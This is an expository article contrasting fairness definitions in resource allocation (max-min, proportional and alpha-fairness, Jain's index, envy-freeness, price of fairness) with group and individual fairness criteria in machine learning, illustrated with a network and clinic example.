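# Fairness in resource allocation and fairness in machine learning: attribute removal by preprocessing, and why the definitions differ

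## Two meanings of fairness

Fairness is a technical term in computer science, engineering and economics for a property of decisions that affect several parties at once. Two research traditions have each developed many definitions of it. One studies how to divide something scarce, such as network capacity or hospital beds. The other is part of machine learning, in which programs find patterns in past cases and use them to predict new ones. Researchers in this tradition worry that race, sex or a similar trait will shape the predictions.

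In *Fairness*, a guest lecture for AI students in Amsterdam, Endriss (2024) defined fairness in one sentence for each tradition. In machine learning, a predicted value should be statistically independent of sensitive attributes such as gender or ethnicity. In philosophy and economics, a decision that affects a group of individuals should adequately balance their interests. Endriss thought the machine-learning definition was important but rather narrow, and admitted that the second definition leaves nearly everything open, including what "adequately" means.

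Within computing, work on dividing resources fairly predates work on fair machine learning. Donahue and Kleinberg (2019), in *Fairness and Utilization in Allocating Resources with Uncertain Demand*, trace the work on division to the 1980s and 1990s, when researchers needed rules for sharing computer systems. Fair machine learning has a forerunner in psychometrics, where researchers have studied since the 1960s whether educational tests fairly predict performance at school or work. *This Thing Called Fairness* (2019) discusses resource division and machine learning alongside a third quantitative problem, voting, and warns that the technical definitions of fairness can differ substantially.

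### Dividing a scarce resource

An allocator holds a fixed amount of something that several parties want. This amount is the *capacity*, such as the number of beds on a ward or the data rate that a cable can carry. Each party is a *user* (papers also write "player", "agent" or "consumer"). A user can be a person, an airline waiting for a landing slot, or a stream of data crossing a network. *Utility* is a number that measures how much a user gains from what it receives. For an internet provider's customer, it might be the transmission rate, in which case the utilities add up to the total traffic on the network.

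In *The Price of Fairness*, Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis combine these elements in a general model. A central decision maker chooses one of the allocations that the capacity permits. Each user has a utility function, which turns the chosen allocation into a number, and the decision maker knows all of these functions beforehand. Their small example has two users and two resources. A user's utility is the square root of the sum of the fractions it receives of the two resources. If one user takes everything, its utility is √2, about 1.41, and the other's is zero. If they split both resources evenly, each has a utility of 1, for a total of 2. Because of the square root, each extra piece adds less utility than the one before, so in this example even a decision maker who cares only about total utility will divide the resources between the users.

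Maximizing the total often means giving everything to one group. Donahue and Kleinberg imagine a committee that has two generators to allocate between two villages on a stormy coast. Each generator can restore power to one house. In any given week, village A has a 40% chance that two of its houses lose power, and village B has a 70% chance that three do; otherwise no houses lose power. The committee must place the generators before it knows where the storm will strike. Placing both in village B restores power to an average of 1.4 houses a week, compared with 1.1 for one in each village and 0.8 for both in village A. A committee that wants the highest average therefore puts both in village B, and no house in village A ever gets a generator.

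Complaints of this sort have stopped real plans. The US Federal Aviation Administration has to revise its flight schedules whenever the weather is bad, and delays cost American passenger airlines an estimated $10 billion in the year to September 2008. Researchers devised schedules that would minimise the total cost, but according to Bertsimas and colleagues, the vast majority were never implemented, ostensibly because some airlines would have been worse off than under existing practice.

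In this tradition, the question is whether anyone's share is too small, regardless of who they are. This is easy to miss because the allocation literature also uses the word "discrimination". In *A Quantitative Measure Of Fairness And Discrimination For Resource Allocation*, Jain, Chiu and Hawe (1984) consider a scheme that divides $20 among 100 people by giving $2 to each of ten and nothing to the other ninety. They compute a "fair allocation mark", which is $2 in this case, and call any user who gets less than the mark "discriminated". The scheme scores 10% on their fairness index. The calculation doesn't depend on whether the ninety share a race or sex.

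### Predicting an unknown label

In machine learning, the decision depends on something the decision maker does not know. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018), a catalogue of the field's vocabulary and assumptions, uses lending as a running example. A bank wants to know whether an applicant will repay a loan. This outcome is the *label*, 1 for repayment and 0 for default, and the bank has to decide before it is known. The bank does have *features*, which are facts on file such as employment and credit history.

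The bank's engineers use past cases with both features and labels to fit a *predictor*, a function that takes a person's features and returns an estimate of the label, usually as a probability. A *decision rule* then turns estimates into actions, such as granting a loan to everyone whose estimated chance of repayment is at least 80%. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, define the rule more generally as the probability of taking an action for a person with given visible attributes, which allows for lotteries. The distinction between predictor and rule matters because two banks can use the same predictor and still treat the same applicant differently, if one sets its cutoff at 80% and the other at 90%.

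A *protected attribute* is a trait, such as race or sex, on which decisions are not supposed to depend. Discrimination law lists such traits for employment, credit and housing. In other domains somebody has to choose them, and Mitchell and colleagues stress that the choice depends heavily on context, since the racial groups that matter, for example, vary from one society to another. The attribute divides the population into groups, and researchers assess fairness by comparing them. Most work considers one attribute at a time, so it can miss that a system treats black women unfairly even when it treats women overall and black people overall acceptably.

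The last term is the *base rate*, the share of a group with the positive label. If 90 of 100 applicants in a group would repay, the group's base rate is 90%. Base rates can differ between groups, and much of the later mathematics depends on whether they do.

They are also only as reliable as the records they use. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of pretrial risk assessment, where officials predict whether a person awaiting trial will commit a crime if released. The label in the data is usually a new arrest, so a group that the police arrest more readily for the same conduct will look more criminal than it is. Loan records that cover only formal banks can understate how reliably immigrant communities repay, because these communities have, at least historically, done more of their lending informally. A bank also never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

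### How Li and colleagues state the contrast

Fairness in resource allocation and fairness in machine learning were seldom discussed together, but *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning* (Li, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2019) discusses both. Federated learning trains one model on data that stay on many separate devices, such as phones, and the resulting model can be accurate on average but perform badly on some devices. The paper takes its remedy from research on wireless networks, so its related-work section explains how "fairness" in that field differs from "fairness" in machine learning.

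The paper describes resource allocation as the problem of dividing "a scarce shared resource", such as communication time or power, among many users. Maximising total throughput may leave some users with poor service, but a provider wants to improve service for everyone while keeping the total high. In machine learning, fairness typically means "the protection of some specific attribute(s)", and the paper names two common ways to achieve it. Engineers can preprocess the data by removing information about the protected attribute before they train the model. Or they can adjust the prediction threshold after training, for instance by requiring a 75% estimated chance of loan repayment for one group and 80% for another. Other work builds fairness constraints into training.

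Li and colleagues treat fairness as a resource allocation problem, in which the shared model is the resource and the devices are the users. The devices are not sorted by race or sex, and in many networks they could not be. Li and colleagues call their notion "device-level" fairness and note that it is finer-grained than attribute-level fairness. It requires similar accuracy across devices, whereas attribute-level definitions often require identical accuracy across groups.

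This is a useful overview, but it is a few paragraphs of literature review, and it describes the machine-learning side mostly through its techniques. Preprocessing and threshold adjustment are ways of reaching a goal. Before moving a threshold, an engineer must decide what should be equal across groups, such as the share of people selected or the share of good borrowers who get a loan. These goals can conflict, and an engineer can't choose among them just by deciding to "protect an attribute".

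Finocchiaro, Maio and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging Machine Learning and Mechanism Design towards Algorithmic Fairness*, instead locate the difference in how each field sets up its optimisation problem. Mechanism design, the study of rules for auctions, school places, markets and the like, covers much of the allocation tradition. They observe that its designers typically maximise an objective made of utilities. In machine learning, fairness is typically a constraint. The engineer maximises accuracy or profit among the models that pass a test of parity between groups, and does not look for the fairest one.

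The two fields also make different assumptions. A mechanism designer often assumes that preferences are known, and can miss systematic discrimination against a group. Machine-learning definitions mostly assume that a positive decision is worth the same to everybody. Mitchell and colleagues counter that refusing someone a loan for an education will probably change that person's life far more than refusing a similar sum for a holiday home. A utility function can record this difference, which is lost when the only label is whether the person would repay.

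Finocchiaro and colleagues add an example from online advertising, where systems predict who will click on an advertisement and then auction the space. A job advertisement may reach men more often than women merely because it competes with a different set of advertisements aimed at women. The competition for space causes this disparity, so an audit of the click predictor alone could miss it.

### When the decision itself is scarce

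Advertising space is one of many things that people both ration and make predictions about. In *Resource-constrained Fairness*, Goethals, Delaney and colleagues (2024) give the examples of scholarships, university places and follow-up appointments with a specialist. In each case the positive decision is itself the scarce resource, so once all the places are filled, selecting more people from one group means selecting fewer from another. Even a bank can lend only a limited amount in a given period. Yet they found that most existing tools for fair machine learning do not let users specify a capacity, and a model that is fair at one selection rate may stop being fair if that rate changes.

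Housing for homeless people in Los Angeles County shows why the choice between the two meanings matters. *Fairness in Contextual Resource Allocation Systems* (Jo, Tang et al., 2022) cites 2022 counts of over 69,000 homeless people and only around 30,000 permanent housing units. A questionnaire gives each person a vulnerability score from 0 to 17, which case managers use to decide what kind of housing to recommend. In 2018 a committee of the local homelessness authority reported that the system seemed to match Black and White people to housing at equal rates. Black people nevertheless returned to homelessness more often than any other racial or ethnic group. An auditor who compared only the match rates would miss this difference in what people gained from the match.

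To discuss such cases in the same terms, Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026), in *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings*, treat each protected group as a single user. The group's utility is the share of its members who both have the positive label and receive the resource. If ten ill people in a group of 100 get a doctor's appointment, the group's utility is 0.1, and appointments that go to healthy members add nothing. Bachmat and Livni Navon note that other choices are possible, but this one lets an allocator ask the same questions about a racial group that a network engineer asks about a data flow.

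For example, a hypothetical clinic has a capacity of 20 specialist appointments and serves 200 people, 100 in group A and 100 in group B. Group membership is the protected attribute, and the label is whether a person is ill. Twenty people in each group are ill, so the base rate is 20% in both. An appointment has a utility of 1 for an ill person and 0 for a healthy one. The clinic cannot see who is ill, so it relies on a test, its predictor, which flags some people as ill.

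| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| Ill | 20 | 20 |
| Flagged by the test | 20 | 40 |
| Flagged and ill | 16 | 16 |
| Flagged but healthy | 4 | 24 |
| Ill but not flagged | 4 | 4 |

The test catches 16 of the 20 ill people in each group, but 80% of the people it flags in group A are ill, compared with 40% in group B. Bachmat and Livni Navon use the term *information gap* for such a difference in how well the data identify the people with the positive label. In medicine, it can arise simply because one group's records are poorer than another's. The clinic has 20 appointments for the 60 people flagged, and the test cannot distinguish the ill from the healthy among flagged people in the same group. The clinic therefore needs a decision rule, and reasonable rules will fill the appointments differently.

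## How fairness is defined when a scarce resource is divided among users

Most definitions in the allocation tradition come from problems where the allocator already knows how much each user gains from any share, whereas the clinic has to guess who is ill. The definitions are easiest to learn on a problem of that first kind, such as a small network in which three flows (streams of data from a sender to a receiver) compete for two links. Each link can carry one unit of data per second. Flow A crosses only the first link, flow B crosses only the second, and a long flow crosses both. A flow's utility is its rate.

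If the long flow runs at rate x, A and B can each run at 1 − x at most, so the total throughput is at most x + 2(1 − x), or 2 − x. This total falls as x rises, so an operator who cares only about the total sets x to 0, which gives A and B a full link each and the long flow nothing. The definitions below differ in how far above 0 they set x.

### Max-min fairness

Max-min fairness gives priority to the worst-off user. An allocation is max-min fair if the only way to raise one user's rate is to lower the rate of another user who has the same or less. A filling procedure produces this allocation by starting every flow at zero and raising all the rates at the same speed. When a link fills up, the procedure freezes every flow that crosses it and keeps raising the others, until every flow is frozen. In the example, both links fill when the three rates reach 1/2, so each flow gets 1/2 and the total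 falls from 2 to 1.5.

The freezing step matters when the links differ. Suppose the second link had a capacity of 2. The first link would still fill when the rates reached 1/2, which would freeze A and the long flow, but B could keep rising to 1.5. Stopping B at 1/2 would give the same smallest rate, so the usual short description, "make the smallest utility as large as possible", allows this, but the filling procedure does not. When the procedure ends, every flow has a bottleneck, meaning a full link on which no other flow is faster. On a single link, a router can come close to this allocation without calculating anything, by serving the waiting flows in turn, one packet each.

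Max-min fairness gives the long flow the same rate as each short flow, even though the long flow uses two links and slows down two other flows. In a chain of ten links with a short flow on each, the long flow would still get 1/2 and would hold each of the ten short flows down to 1/2.

### Proportional fairness

Proportional fairness counts gains and losses as percentages of what each user has. Ju, Ghosh and Shroff (2023), in *Achieving Fairness in Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes Using Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard test. Take a candidate allocation x\* and compare it with any other allocation x that the capacity permits. The candidate is proportionally fair if, for every such x,

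sum over all users i of (xᵢ − xᵢ\*) / xᵢ\* ≤ 0.

Each term is one user's proportional change, so the test fails if some feasible change brings percentage gains that outweigh the percentage losses.

The max-min allocation, which gives each flow 1/2, fails the proportional fairness test. Taking 0.1 from the long flow reduces its rate by 20% and lets A and B gain 20% each, so the percentage changes add up to +20%. An allocation of 1/3 to the long flow and 2/3 to each of the others passes. Taking 0.1 from the long flow then reduces its rate by 30% and lets A and B gain 15% each, which adds up to zero. Moving 0.1 the other way also gives zero, and leaving capacity idle makes the sum negative. The total throughput of this allocation is 5/3, or about 1.67.

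The same allocation maximises the sum of the logarithms of the users' rates, which is the other common definition. The slope of log x is 1/x, so when a user's rate changes slightly, its logarithm changes by the proportional change in the rate. At the maximum, therefore, no small change to the allocation can make the sum of the proportional changes positive. Because the logarithm flattens out as x grows, no large change can either.

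In this network, proportional fairness gives every flow the same total amount of capacity. The long flow uses 1/3 of each of two links, A uses 2/3 of one, and B uses 2/3 of the other. No central controller has to compute the allocation. In *Rate control in communication networks*, Kelly, Maulloo and Tan (1998) studied algorithms that generalise a simple scheme in which a sender raises its rate in steady steps and cuts it by a fraction when the network is congested. They showed that these algorithms are stable around a proportionally fair optimum.

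Another example from Ju and colleagues shows how differently the two rules treat a user who gains a lot from the resource. Two jobs compete for one machine, and one earns a higher reward from it. Suppose the rewards are 3 and 1 for a full day's use. Maximising the total gives the first job the whole day. Proportional fairness gives each job half the day, for utilities of 1.5 and 0.5. Max-min fairness gives the first job a quarter of the day and the second three quarters, so both have a utility of 0.75. If the first job's reward rose to 30, its proportionally fair share would still be half the day, but its max-min share would fall to 1/31 of the day.

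### Alpha-fairness

Mo and Walrand, whose definitions Ju and colleagues adopt, put these rules into one family with a single adjustable number, α. An alpha-fair allocation maximises

the sum over all users of xᵢ^(1 − α) / (1 − α), or of log xᵢ when α = 1.

The parameter α controls how much an extra bit of rate counts for users at different rates. The slope of each term is x^(−α), so if A has twice the long flow's rate, an extra bit counts 2^α times as much for the long flow as for A. That factor is 1 when α is 0, 2 when α is 1, 4 when α is 2, and 1,024 when α is 10.

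This is enough to solve the example. An extra bit for the long flow costs A and B the same bit each, so the operator should go on shifting rate until the bit is worth exactly twice as much to the long flow as to A. That happens when ((1 − x)/x)^α = 2, which gives

x = 1 / (1 + 2^(1/α)).

As α approaches 0, 2^(1/α) grows without limit and the long flow's rate approaches 0, its rate under the maximum-throughput allocation. At α = 1, the rate is 1/3, which is the proportionally fair rate. As α goes to infinity, 2^(1/α) approaches 1 and the rate approaches 1/2, which is the max-min fair rate.

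A weighted version multiplies each user's term by a number pᵢ, so that some users count more than others. The mathematics does not determine the weights or α. Lan writes in an encyclopedia article on fairness that people readily accept max-min as fairer than proportional fairness, and proportional fairness as fairer than maximum throughput. Lan adds that it is unclear what it would mean to call α = 3 fairer than α = 2.

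### Jain's index

Alpha-fairness selects an allocation. An engineer may instead want to grade one that already exists, and for this Jain, Chiu and Hawe proposed the index that gives the scheme for sharing out $20 a score of 10%. For n users it is

(sum of the xᵢ)² / (n × sum of the xᵢ²).

They arrived at it by listing four requirements for a good index and finding that the existing ones did not meet them all. The index should work for any number of users and lie between 0 and 1. It should not depend on the unit of measurement, which rules out the variance, because payments of 1, 3 and 5 dollars have a variance of 4 in dollars but 40,000 in cents. It should also respond to any change in the allocation, which rules out the ratio of the smallest share to the largest, because that ratio is 1/5 for payments of 1, 3 and 5 dollars and also for 1, 4 and 5.

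For the proportionally fair allocation in the example, the rates add up to 5/3 and their squares add up to 1, so the index is (25/9)/3, or about 0.93.

| α | Long flow | A and B, each | Total throughput | Jain's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (maximum throughput) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 1/2 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.80 | 0.82 |
| 1 (proportional) | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.67 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 1.59 | 0.98 |
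| ∞ (max-min) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 1 |

In this network, every step towards equality reduces total throughput. The index measures only equality, so it would still be 1 if the operator ran all three flows at 0.1 and left most of both links idle.

The index also depends on what the engineer measures. *A Quantitative Measure Of Fairness And Discrimination For Resource Allocation* leaves this choice open and lists several candidates for networks, including response time, throughput, and throughput multiplied by the number of hops (links crossed). The last is for those who think long-distance users should expect a lower rate, and it reverses the ranking in the table. The long flow's rate now counts double, so the proportionally fair allocation becomes 2/3 for everyone and scores 1. The max-min allocation becomes 1 for the long flow and 1/2 for the others, and scores 0.89. Where one customer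 pays twice as much as another, Jain and colleagues divide each share by the customer's "right" to it, and the index reaches 1 when the first customer has two thirds of the resource.

### The axioms, and why no attribute enters

Even when the inputs are settled, two reasonable indices can give very different results. Lan compares shares of 1, 2 and 3 with shares of 1, 10 and 100. Jain's index is 0.86 for the first set and 0.41 for the second, so the first looks about twice as fair. The ratio of the smallest share to the largest is 0.33 for the first set and 0.01 for the second, so the first looks 33 times as fair. One response is to write down basic requirements, called axioms, and work out which measures satisfy them all.

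The best-known case is from 1950. Nash, in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two people who can both gain from an agreement but must settle on which one. His solution rests on four axioms:

- Rescaling one person's utility, say by doubling all the numbers, does not change which agreement is chosen.
- No other possible agreement would be better for one person and at least as good for the other.
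- Removing an option that was not going to be chosen makes no difference.
- If the two people's positions are interchangeable, they get the same utility (*symmetry*).

The only rule that satisfies all four axioms is to maximise the product of the two people's gains over what they would have without an agreement. Maximising a product is the same as maximising the sum of the logarithms, so if no agreement means a utility of zero, Nash's rule is proportional fairness. In the example of the two jobs, raising one job's reward from 3 to 30 only rescales its utility. This changed the max-min division of the day but, as the first axiom requires, left the proportionally fair one unchanged.

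*An Axiomatic Theory of Fairness* (Lan, Kao and colleagues, 2009) derives a family of fairness measures, including Jain's index and alpha-fairness, from five axioms: continuity, homogeneity, saturation, partition and starvation. The partition axiom allows a population to be graded by grading its parts and combining the results, however it is divided. The starvation axiom requires that an equal split between two users score at least as well as giving everything to one of them. Each measure in the family multiplies a power of the total by a term that depends only on each user's fraction of the total. In Jain's index the power is zero, so the total has no effect and the index does not penalize idle links. Other powers give the alpha-fair objectives, under which wasted capacity always counts against an allocation.

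Symmetry follows from the five axioms, though it isn't one of them. Lan and colleagues prove that their measures are Schur-concave, which means that making an allocation more equal never lowers its score. Every Schur-concave function is symmetric, so the score doesn't depend on which user receives which amount. For three users, f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = f(x₂, x₃, x₁), and likewise for any other reordering.

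For protected attributes, the most important property of these measures is their symmetry. A symmetric measure does not take race as an input, so it cannot distinguish a lottery from a colour bar. The $20 scheme scores 10% whether the allocator picks the ten recipients by race, by age or by drawing lots.

But symmetry does not make an allocation independent of race, since race can affect the utilities or the constraints. In the example, symmetry guarantees equal treatment for A and B because their positions are interchangeable. The long flow's position differs, and under proportional fairness it gets half as much as they do. If long flows mostly served remote villages, and most of one ethnic group lived there, a symmetric rule would give that group slower connections.

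An allocator can also give up symmetry deliberately. Nash assumed that his two bargainers were "equal in bargaining skill", which is a substantive assumption. Buoncristiani, Brito and Intriligator (1977), in *A New Approach to the Nash Bargaining Problem*, dropped the symmetry axiom and let the outcome depend on the status quo and on what each side could threaten. They got a class of solutions but no simple formula. The weights pᵢ in alpha-fairness are a more limited way to treat users differently. They could reflect what each user pays or, if someone chose to, a protected attribute.

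### Envy-freeness and equitability

Economists and mathematicians who study fair division, such as how to cut a cake, often define fairness by how the users themselves value the shares. An allocation is *envy-free* if no user prefers another user's share to its own. It is *equitable* if all users get the same utility from their own shares. In the network example, an allocation can meet one of these definitions without meeting the other.

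Here a share is a bundle of capacity on the two links. Under proportional fairness, the long flow holds 1/3 of each link, and A holds 2/3 of the first link only. The long flow does not envy A, because A's bundle has no capacity on the second link and would give the long flow a rate of zero. A does not envy the long flow either, because that bundle would cut A's rate to 1/3. The allocation is therefore envy-free, but it is not equitable, because the rates are 1/3 and 2/3. The maximum-throughput allocation is also envy-free, even though the long flow has no capacity, because neither of the other bundles would raise its rate above zero. Of the three main allocations, only max-min is equitable.

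An allocation can also be equitable without being envy-free. Two flatmates, Ana and Ben, each divide 10 points between two rooms. Ana gives 7 to the front room and 3 to the back, and Ben does the opposite. If Ana gets the back room and Ben the front, the allocation is equitable because both have a utility of 3, but each envies the other.

Equitability requires a common scale on which Ana's 3 and Ben's 3 mean the same thing, but envy-freeness requires only that each person can rank the shares, so it can be used where nobody trusts comparisons between people. Researchers have also adapted it to compare groups of people. If all users have the same budget and buy what they like at common prices, nobody envies another user's bundle, because they could have bought it themselves. The proportionally fair allocation is the result of such a market. With a budget of 1 for each flow and a price of 1.5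 for a full link, the long flow can afford 1/3 of both links and A can afford 2/3 of one. Lan cites a stronger result from economics: if preferences are diverse enough and form a continuum, only buying with equal budgets gives an allocation that is both envy-free and free of waste.

### The price of fairness

Equality cost throughput in every row of the table. The *price of fairness* measures this loss. As *Tight bounds for the price of fairness* (2025) puts the definition, it is the relative loss of efficiency compared with the allocation that maximises total utility:

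(maximum total utility − total utility of the fair allocation) / maximum total utility.

In the example, the price of proportional fairness is (2 − 5/3)/2, or about 17%, and the price of max-min fairness is (2 − 1.5)/2, or 25%.

In 2011, Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis proved upper bounds on the price of fairness, the fraction of the maximum total utility that is lost when a resource is allocated fairly. The bounds assume that all n users would reach the same maximum utility if served alone, and that any blend of two possible allocations is also possible. The loss is then at most 1 − 4n/(n + 1)² under max-min fairness and at most 1 − (2√n − 1)/n under proportional fairness. For three users these bounds are 25% and about 18%, so the two-link network reaches the worst case for max-min fairness and comes close to it for proportional fairness. With ten users the bounds rise to 67% and 47%, and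 both approach 100% as the number of users grows.

The max-min bound is tight, which means that some problem reaches it. The 2011 work left gaps for proportional fairness, and *The tight bound for the price of fairness* (2024) gives a tight bound for that case with any number of users, even when their maximum utilities differ. The paper also extends the max-min result to unequal maximum utilities.

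The actual loss of throughput can be far below the worst-case bound. In the chain of ten links with eleven flows, max-min fairness reduces total throughput by 45%, while the bound is 69%. Proportional fairness reduces it by only 8%, because it gives the long flow just 1/11 of a link's capacity and each short flow 10/11. An operator with a real network can calculate the loss directly instead of relying on the bound.

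The calculation adds up different users' utilities, so it needs a common scale, just as equitability does. Megabits per second are easy to add, but it is harder to say how much total utility a hospital loses by treating one patient before another.

### What counts as a user

All of these definitions take the list of users as given. Changing the list can change which allocation is fair, even when the resource and the rule stay the same.

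If the owner of the long flow splits it into two flows over the same route, each link carries three flows, and max-min fairness gives each flow 1/3. The owner's total rises from 1/2 to 2/3, while A and B drop to 1/3 each. With four flows, the owner gets 4/5. Proportional fairness gives the owner a smaller share, but splitting still raises it from 1/3 to 1/2 with two flows and to 2/3 with four. Under max-min fairness with the long flow split in two, Jain's index is still 1 when computed over flows, but 0.89 when computed over owners.

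Alternatively, suppose that the long flow and A belong to one household and B belongs to another, and that the operator applies max-min fairness to the households' total rates. Each household then gets a rate of 1, which is possible only if the long flow gets zero. This is the maximum-throughput allocation, whereas max-min fairness among individual flows gave the long flow as much as any other flow.

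Briscoe, who worked at BT and University College London, based his criticism in *Flow Rate Fairness* (2007) on this weakness. Internet engineers had long judged fairness by comparing the rates of flows, a practice he called "self-referential dogma". He argued that people, companies and institutions can have a claim to fair treatment, but a flow is only a transfer of information between two applications. Judging fairness by flow rates is like calling food rations fair because the boxes are the same size, however many boxes each person gets. File-sharing programs were already exploiting this by opening more connections and keeping them open for longer. Users can also collude. If three pairs of computers relay parts of one another's traffic, their three flows look like nine to the router in the middle.

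Briscoe's second complaint was that a router that equalises rates at each instant ignores how much each user receives over time. Similarly, suppose a refugee camp divides each loaf of bread equally among whoever is in the queue. If one person is in every queue and the others are always different, the equal division of each loaf is little evidence that the bread is shared fairly.

He also argued that rate is the wrong thing to divide. Equal rates do not mean equal benefits, because the benefit per bit can differ by ten orders of magnitude between a text message and a video. They do not mean equal costs either, because sending data on an uncongested network imposes no cost on other people. Under his alternative, cost fairness, users are accountable for the congestion they cause. If two users send 200 and 300 kilobits per second into a line that carries 450, a tenth of the traffic exceeds the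 line's capacity. Over half a second, the first user is responsible for 10 kilobits of congestion and the second for 15. This measure adds up across flows and over time, so users gain nothing by splitting a flow.

Briscoe relied on Kelly's 1997 work, which showed that users who bear the cost of the congestion they cause will settle on rates that maximise their combined utility. These rates are proportionally fair, with weights that reflect how much cost each user is prepared to bear. Kelly also showed that such users would choose max-min rates only if they all had the same odd preferences, valuing a very low rate hardly any less than a very high one. This is a strong argument against max-min fairness between flows, but not against max-min fairness in general, and Briscoe allowed that the rule could make sense for dividing "something like utility among users".

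Cost fairness has its own bias, since richer users can afford to cause more congestion. Briscoe accepted this as "realistic" and summed up the principle as getting what you pay for. He thought institutions could apply other standards internally. For example, a university could buy capacity on the market and divide it equally among its students.

Some engineers agreed about the problem but not the solution. In a mailing-list thread in January 2007, Sergey Gorinsky wrote that fairness should be tied to the humans behind the traffic, which would require a very different kind of network. Wroclawski (2007), in *why fair sharing?*, quoted him and recommended Briscoe's draft. Antonov (2007) replied that the draft was mostly what he had been arguing, but that considering costs while ignoring benefits was bad economics, because internet providers maximise profit and will look after their most profitable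 customers.

The main defence of flow rates came from the internet standards community in RFC 5290, a Network Working Group memo. RFC 5290 argues that rough equality between flows is an appropriate goal for "simple best-effort traffic", ordinary traffic for which the network promises no particular speed. It does not present this as the only possible or desirable goal. This claim is much weaker than the one Briscoe attacked, and it treats equal flow rates as a workable convention for one class of traffic without suggesting that flows have rights.

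## How fairness is defined as the protection of an attribute

An engineer can compute a max-min allocation or Jain's index without knowing anyone's race or sex. Most machine-learning definitions of fairness depend on that information because they require some rate to be equal across groups, though they differ in which rate.

The clinic with two groups of 100 people can illustrate them if we assume for now that it has an appointment for everyone its test flags. It then selects 20 people from group A and 40 from group B, and 16 of those selected from each group are ill.

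### Criteria that compare groups

In the formulas below, Y is the label, D is the decision (1 for selection, 0 for rejection) and G is the group. The bar means "given", so P(D = 1 | G = a) is the probability of selection for a member of group a.

*Demographic parity*, or statistical parity, means that the decision maker selects the same share of every group:

P(D = 1 | G = a) = P(D = 1 | G = b).

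The formula for demographic parity does not include the label. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) identify two problems with this omission. First, a company could satisfy the formula by accepting the same proportion of applicants from two groups but choosing qualified applicants from one and unqualified applicants from the other, perhaps unintentionally if it had little data on the second group. Second, when base rates differ, demographic parity rules out even a perfect predictor, because a bank that lent to exactly the people who would repay would lend to a larger share of one group.

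They proposed *equal opportunity*, which compares only the people with the positive label:

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = b).

In lending, this means that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whichever group they belong to. The rate on each side is the *true positive rate*. *Equalized odds* adds the same condition for people with the negative label, whose chance of selection is the *false positive rate*:

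P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = b).

A perfect predictor always satisfies both criteria.

*Predictive parity* swaps the positions of the label and the decision:

P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = b).

Predictive parity requires the *positive predictive value*, the share of selected people who have the positive label, to be equal across groups. A doctor who sees the flagged patients would notice if it failed, because flagged patients in one group would have the condition more often than those in the other.

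| Rate at the clinic | Criterion | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| People selected | Demographic parity | 20% | 40% |
| Ill people selected | Equal opportunity | 80% | 80% |
| Healthy people selected | Equalized odds (with the row above) | 5% | 30% |
| Selected people who are ill | Predictive parity | 80% | 40% |

The clinic therefore satisfies equal opportunity and fails the other three.

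*Calibration within groups* applies to a score S, the estimated probability of the positive label, before anyone turns it into a decision:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = g) = s, for every score s and every group g.

Calibration requires that, among the people in each group who score 70%, 70% have the positive label. Flagged people in group A are twice as likely to be ill as those in the other group, so the clinic could not give all flagged people the same score and be calibrated in both groups. It would have to use group membership to score flagged people 80% in group A and 40% in the other group. Calibration can thus require a predictor to use the protected attribute.

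Calibration resembles predictive parity, but Chouldechova (2017) points out in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that a calibrated score can fail predictive parity at a given cutoff. Suppose a bank lends to everyone who scores above 50%, and all its borrowers score either 60% or 90%. In one group, 80 of 100 borrowers score 60%, while in the other, 80 of 100 score 90%. If every score is accurate, 66 borrowers in the first group and 84 in the second will repay, so the predictive values are 66% and 84%.

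### Criteria about individuals

An auditor can check all of these criteria with three columns of data: the group, the label, and the score or decision. Hardt and colleagues call such criteria "oblivious" and prove that they limit what an audit can find by constructing two situations. In one, the best score combines a relevant record, such as a driving history, with the person's group or a stand-in for it, such as the language spoken at home. In the other, the best score is the person's wealth, which differs between the groups and directly affects whether the person repays. The first looks like racial profiling and the second does not, but no oblivious test can tell them apart because the three columns have the same statistics in both.

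Two other criteria use more information and apply to individuals. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, start from the principle that similar people should be treated similarly. They assume a *metric*, a function d(x, y) that measures how different two people are for the task at hand, from 0 for no relevant difference to 1. For a yes-or-no decision, their condition is

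|P(D = 1 for x) − P(D = 1 for y)| ≤ d(x, y).

If two loan applicants are 0.1 apart and one has a 70% chance of a loan, the other's chance must be between 60% and 80%. A strict cutoff violates this condition, because two nearly identical applicants on either side of it have chances of 100% and 0%. The bank would need a lottery for applicants near the cutoff. Giving everybody the same chance always satisfies the condition, so Dwork and colleagues look for the rule that minimizes the decision maker's loss among those that satisfy it. Linear programming can find this rule efficiently.

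Dwork and colleagues call justifying the metric's availability one of the most challenging parts of their framework. They suggest that a regulator might impose the metric or a civil rights organisation propose it, and that it should be public and open to revision. The metric determines what the criterion protects. If two groups are far apart under the metric, the criterion permits very different selection rates. Dwork and colleagues show that the criterion guarantees demographic parity only when the two groups, taken as wholes, are close together under the metric.

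*Counterfactual fairness* replaces the metric with a model of causes. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a decision fair to a person if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group. For someone in group a with features x,

P(D(a) = 1 | X = x, G = a) = P(D(b) = 1 | X = x, G = a),

where D(b) is the decision this person would have received as a member of group b. Working this out takes three steps. The engineer estimates the person's unobserved background factors from the known facts, changes the group in the causal model, and recalculates everything that the group affects, including the person's other features.

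In their example, aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars. Members of one race prefer red cars too, but are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else. A car insurer that ignores race, the protected attribute, and charges more for red cars will unfairly overcharge members of that race. In a linear version of the example, an insurer that uses both race and colour can subtract the part of the preference for red cars that comes from race, so its prediction depends only on aggressiveness and its prices are fair.

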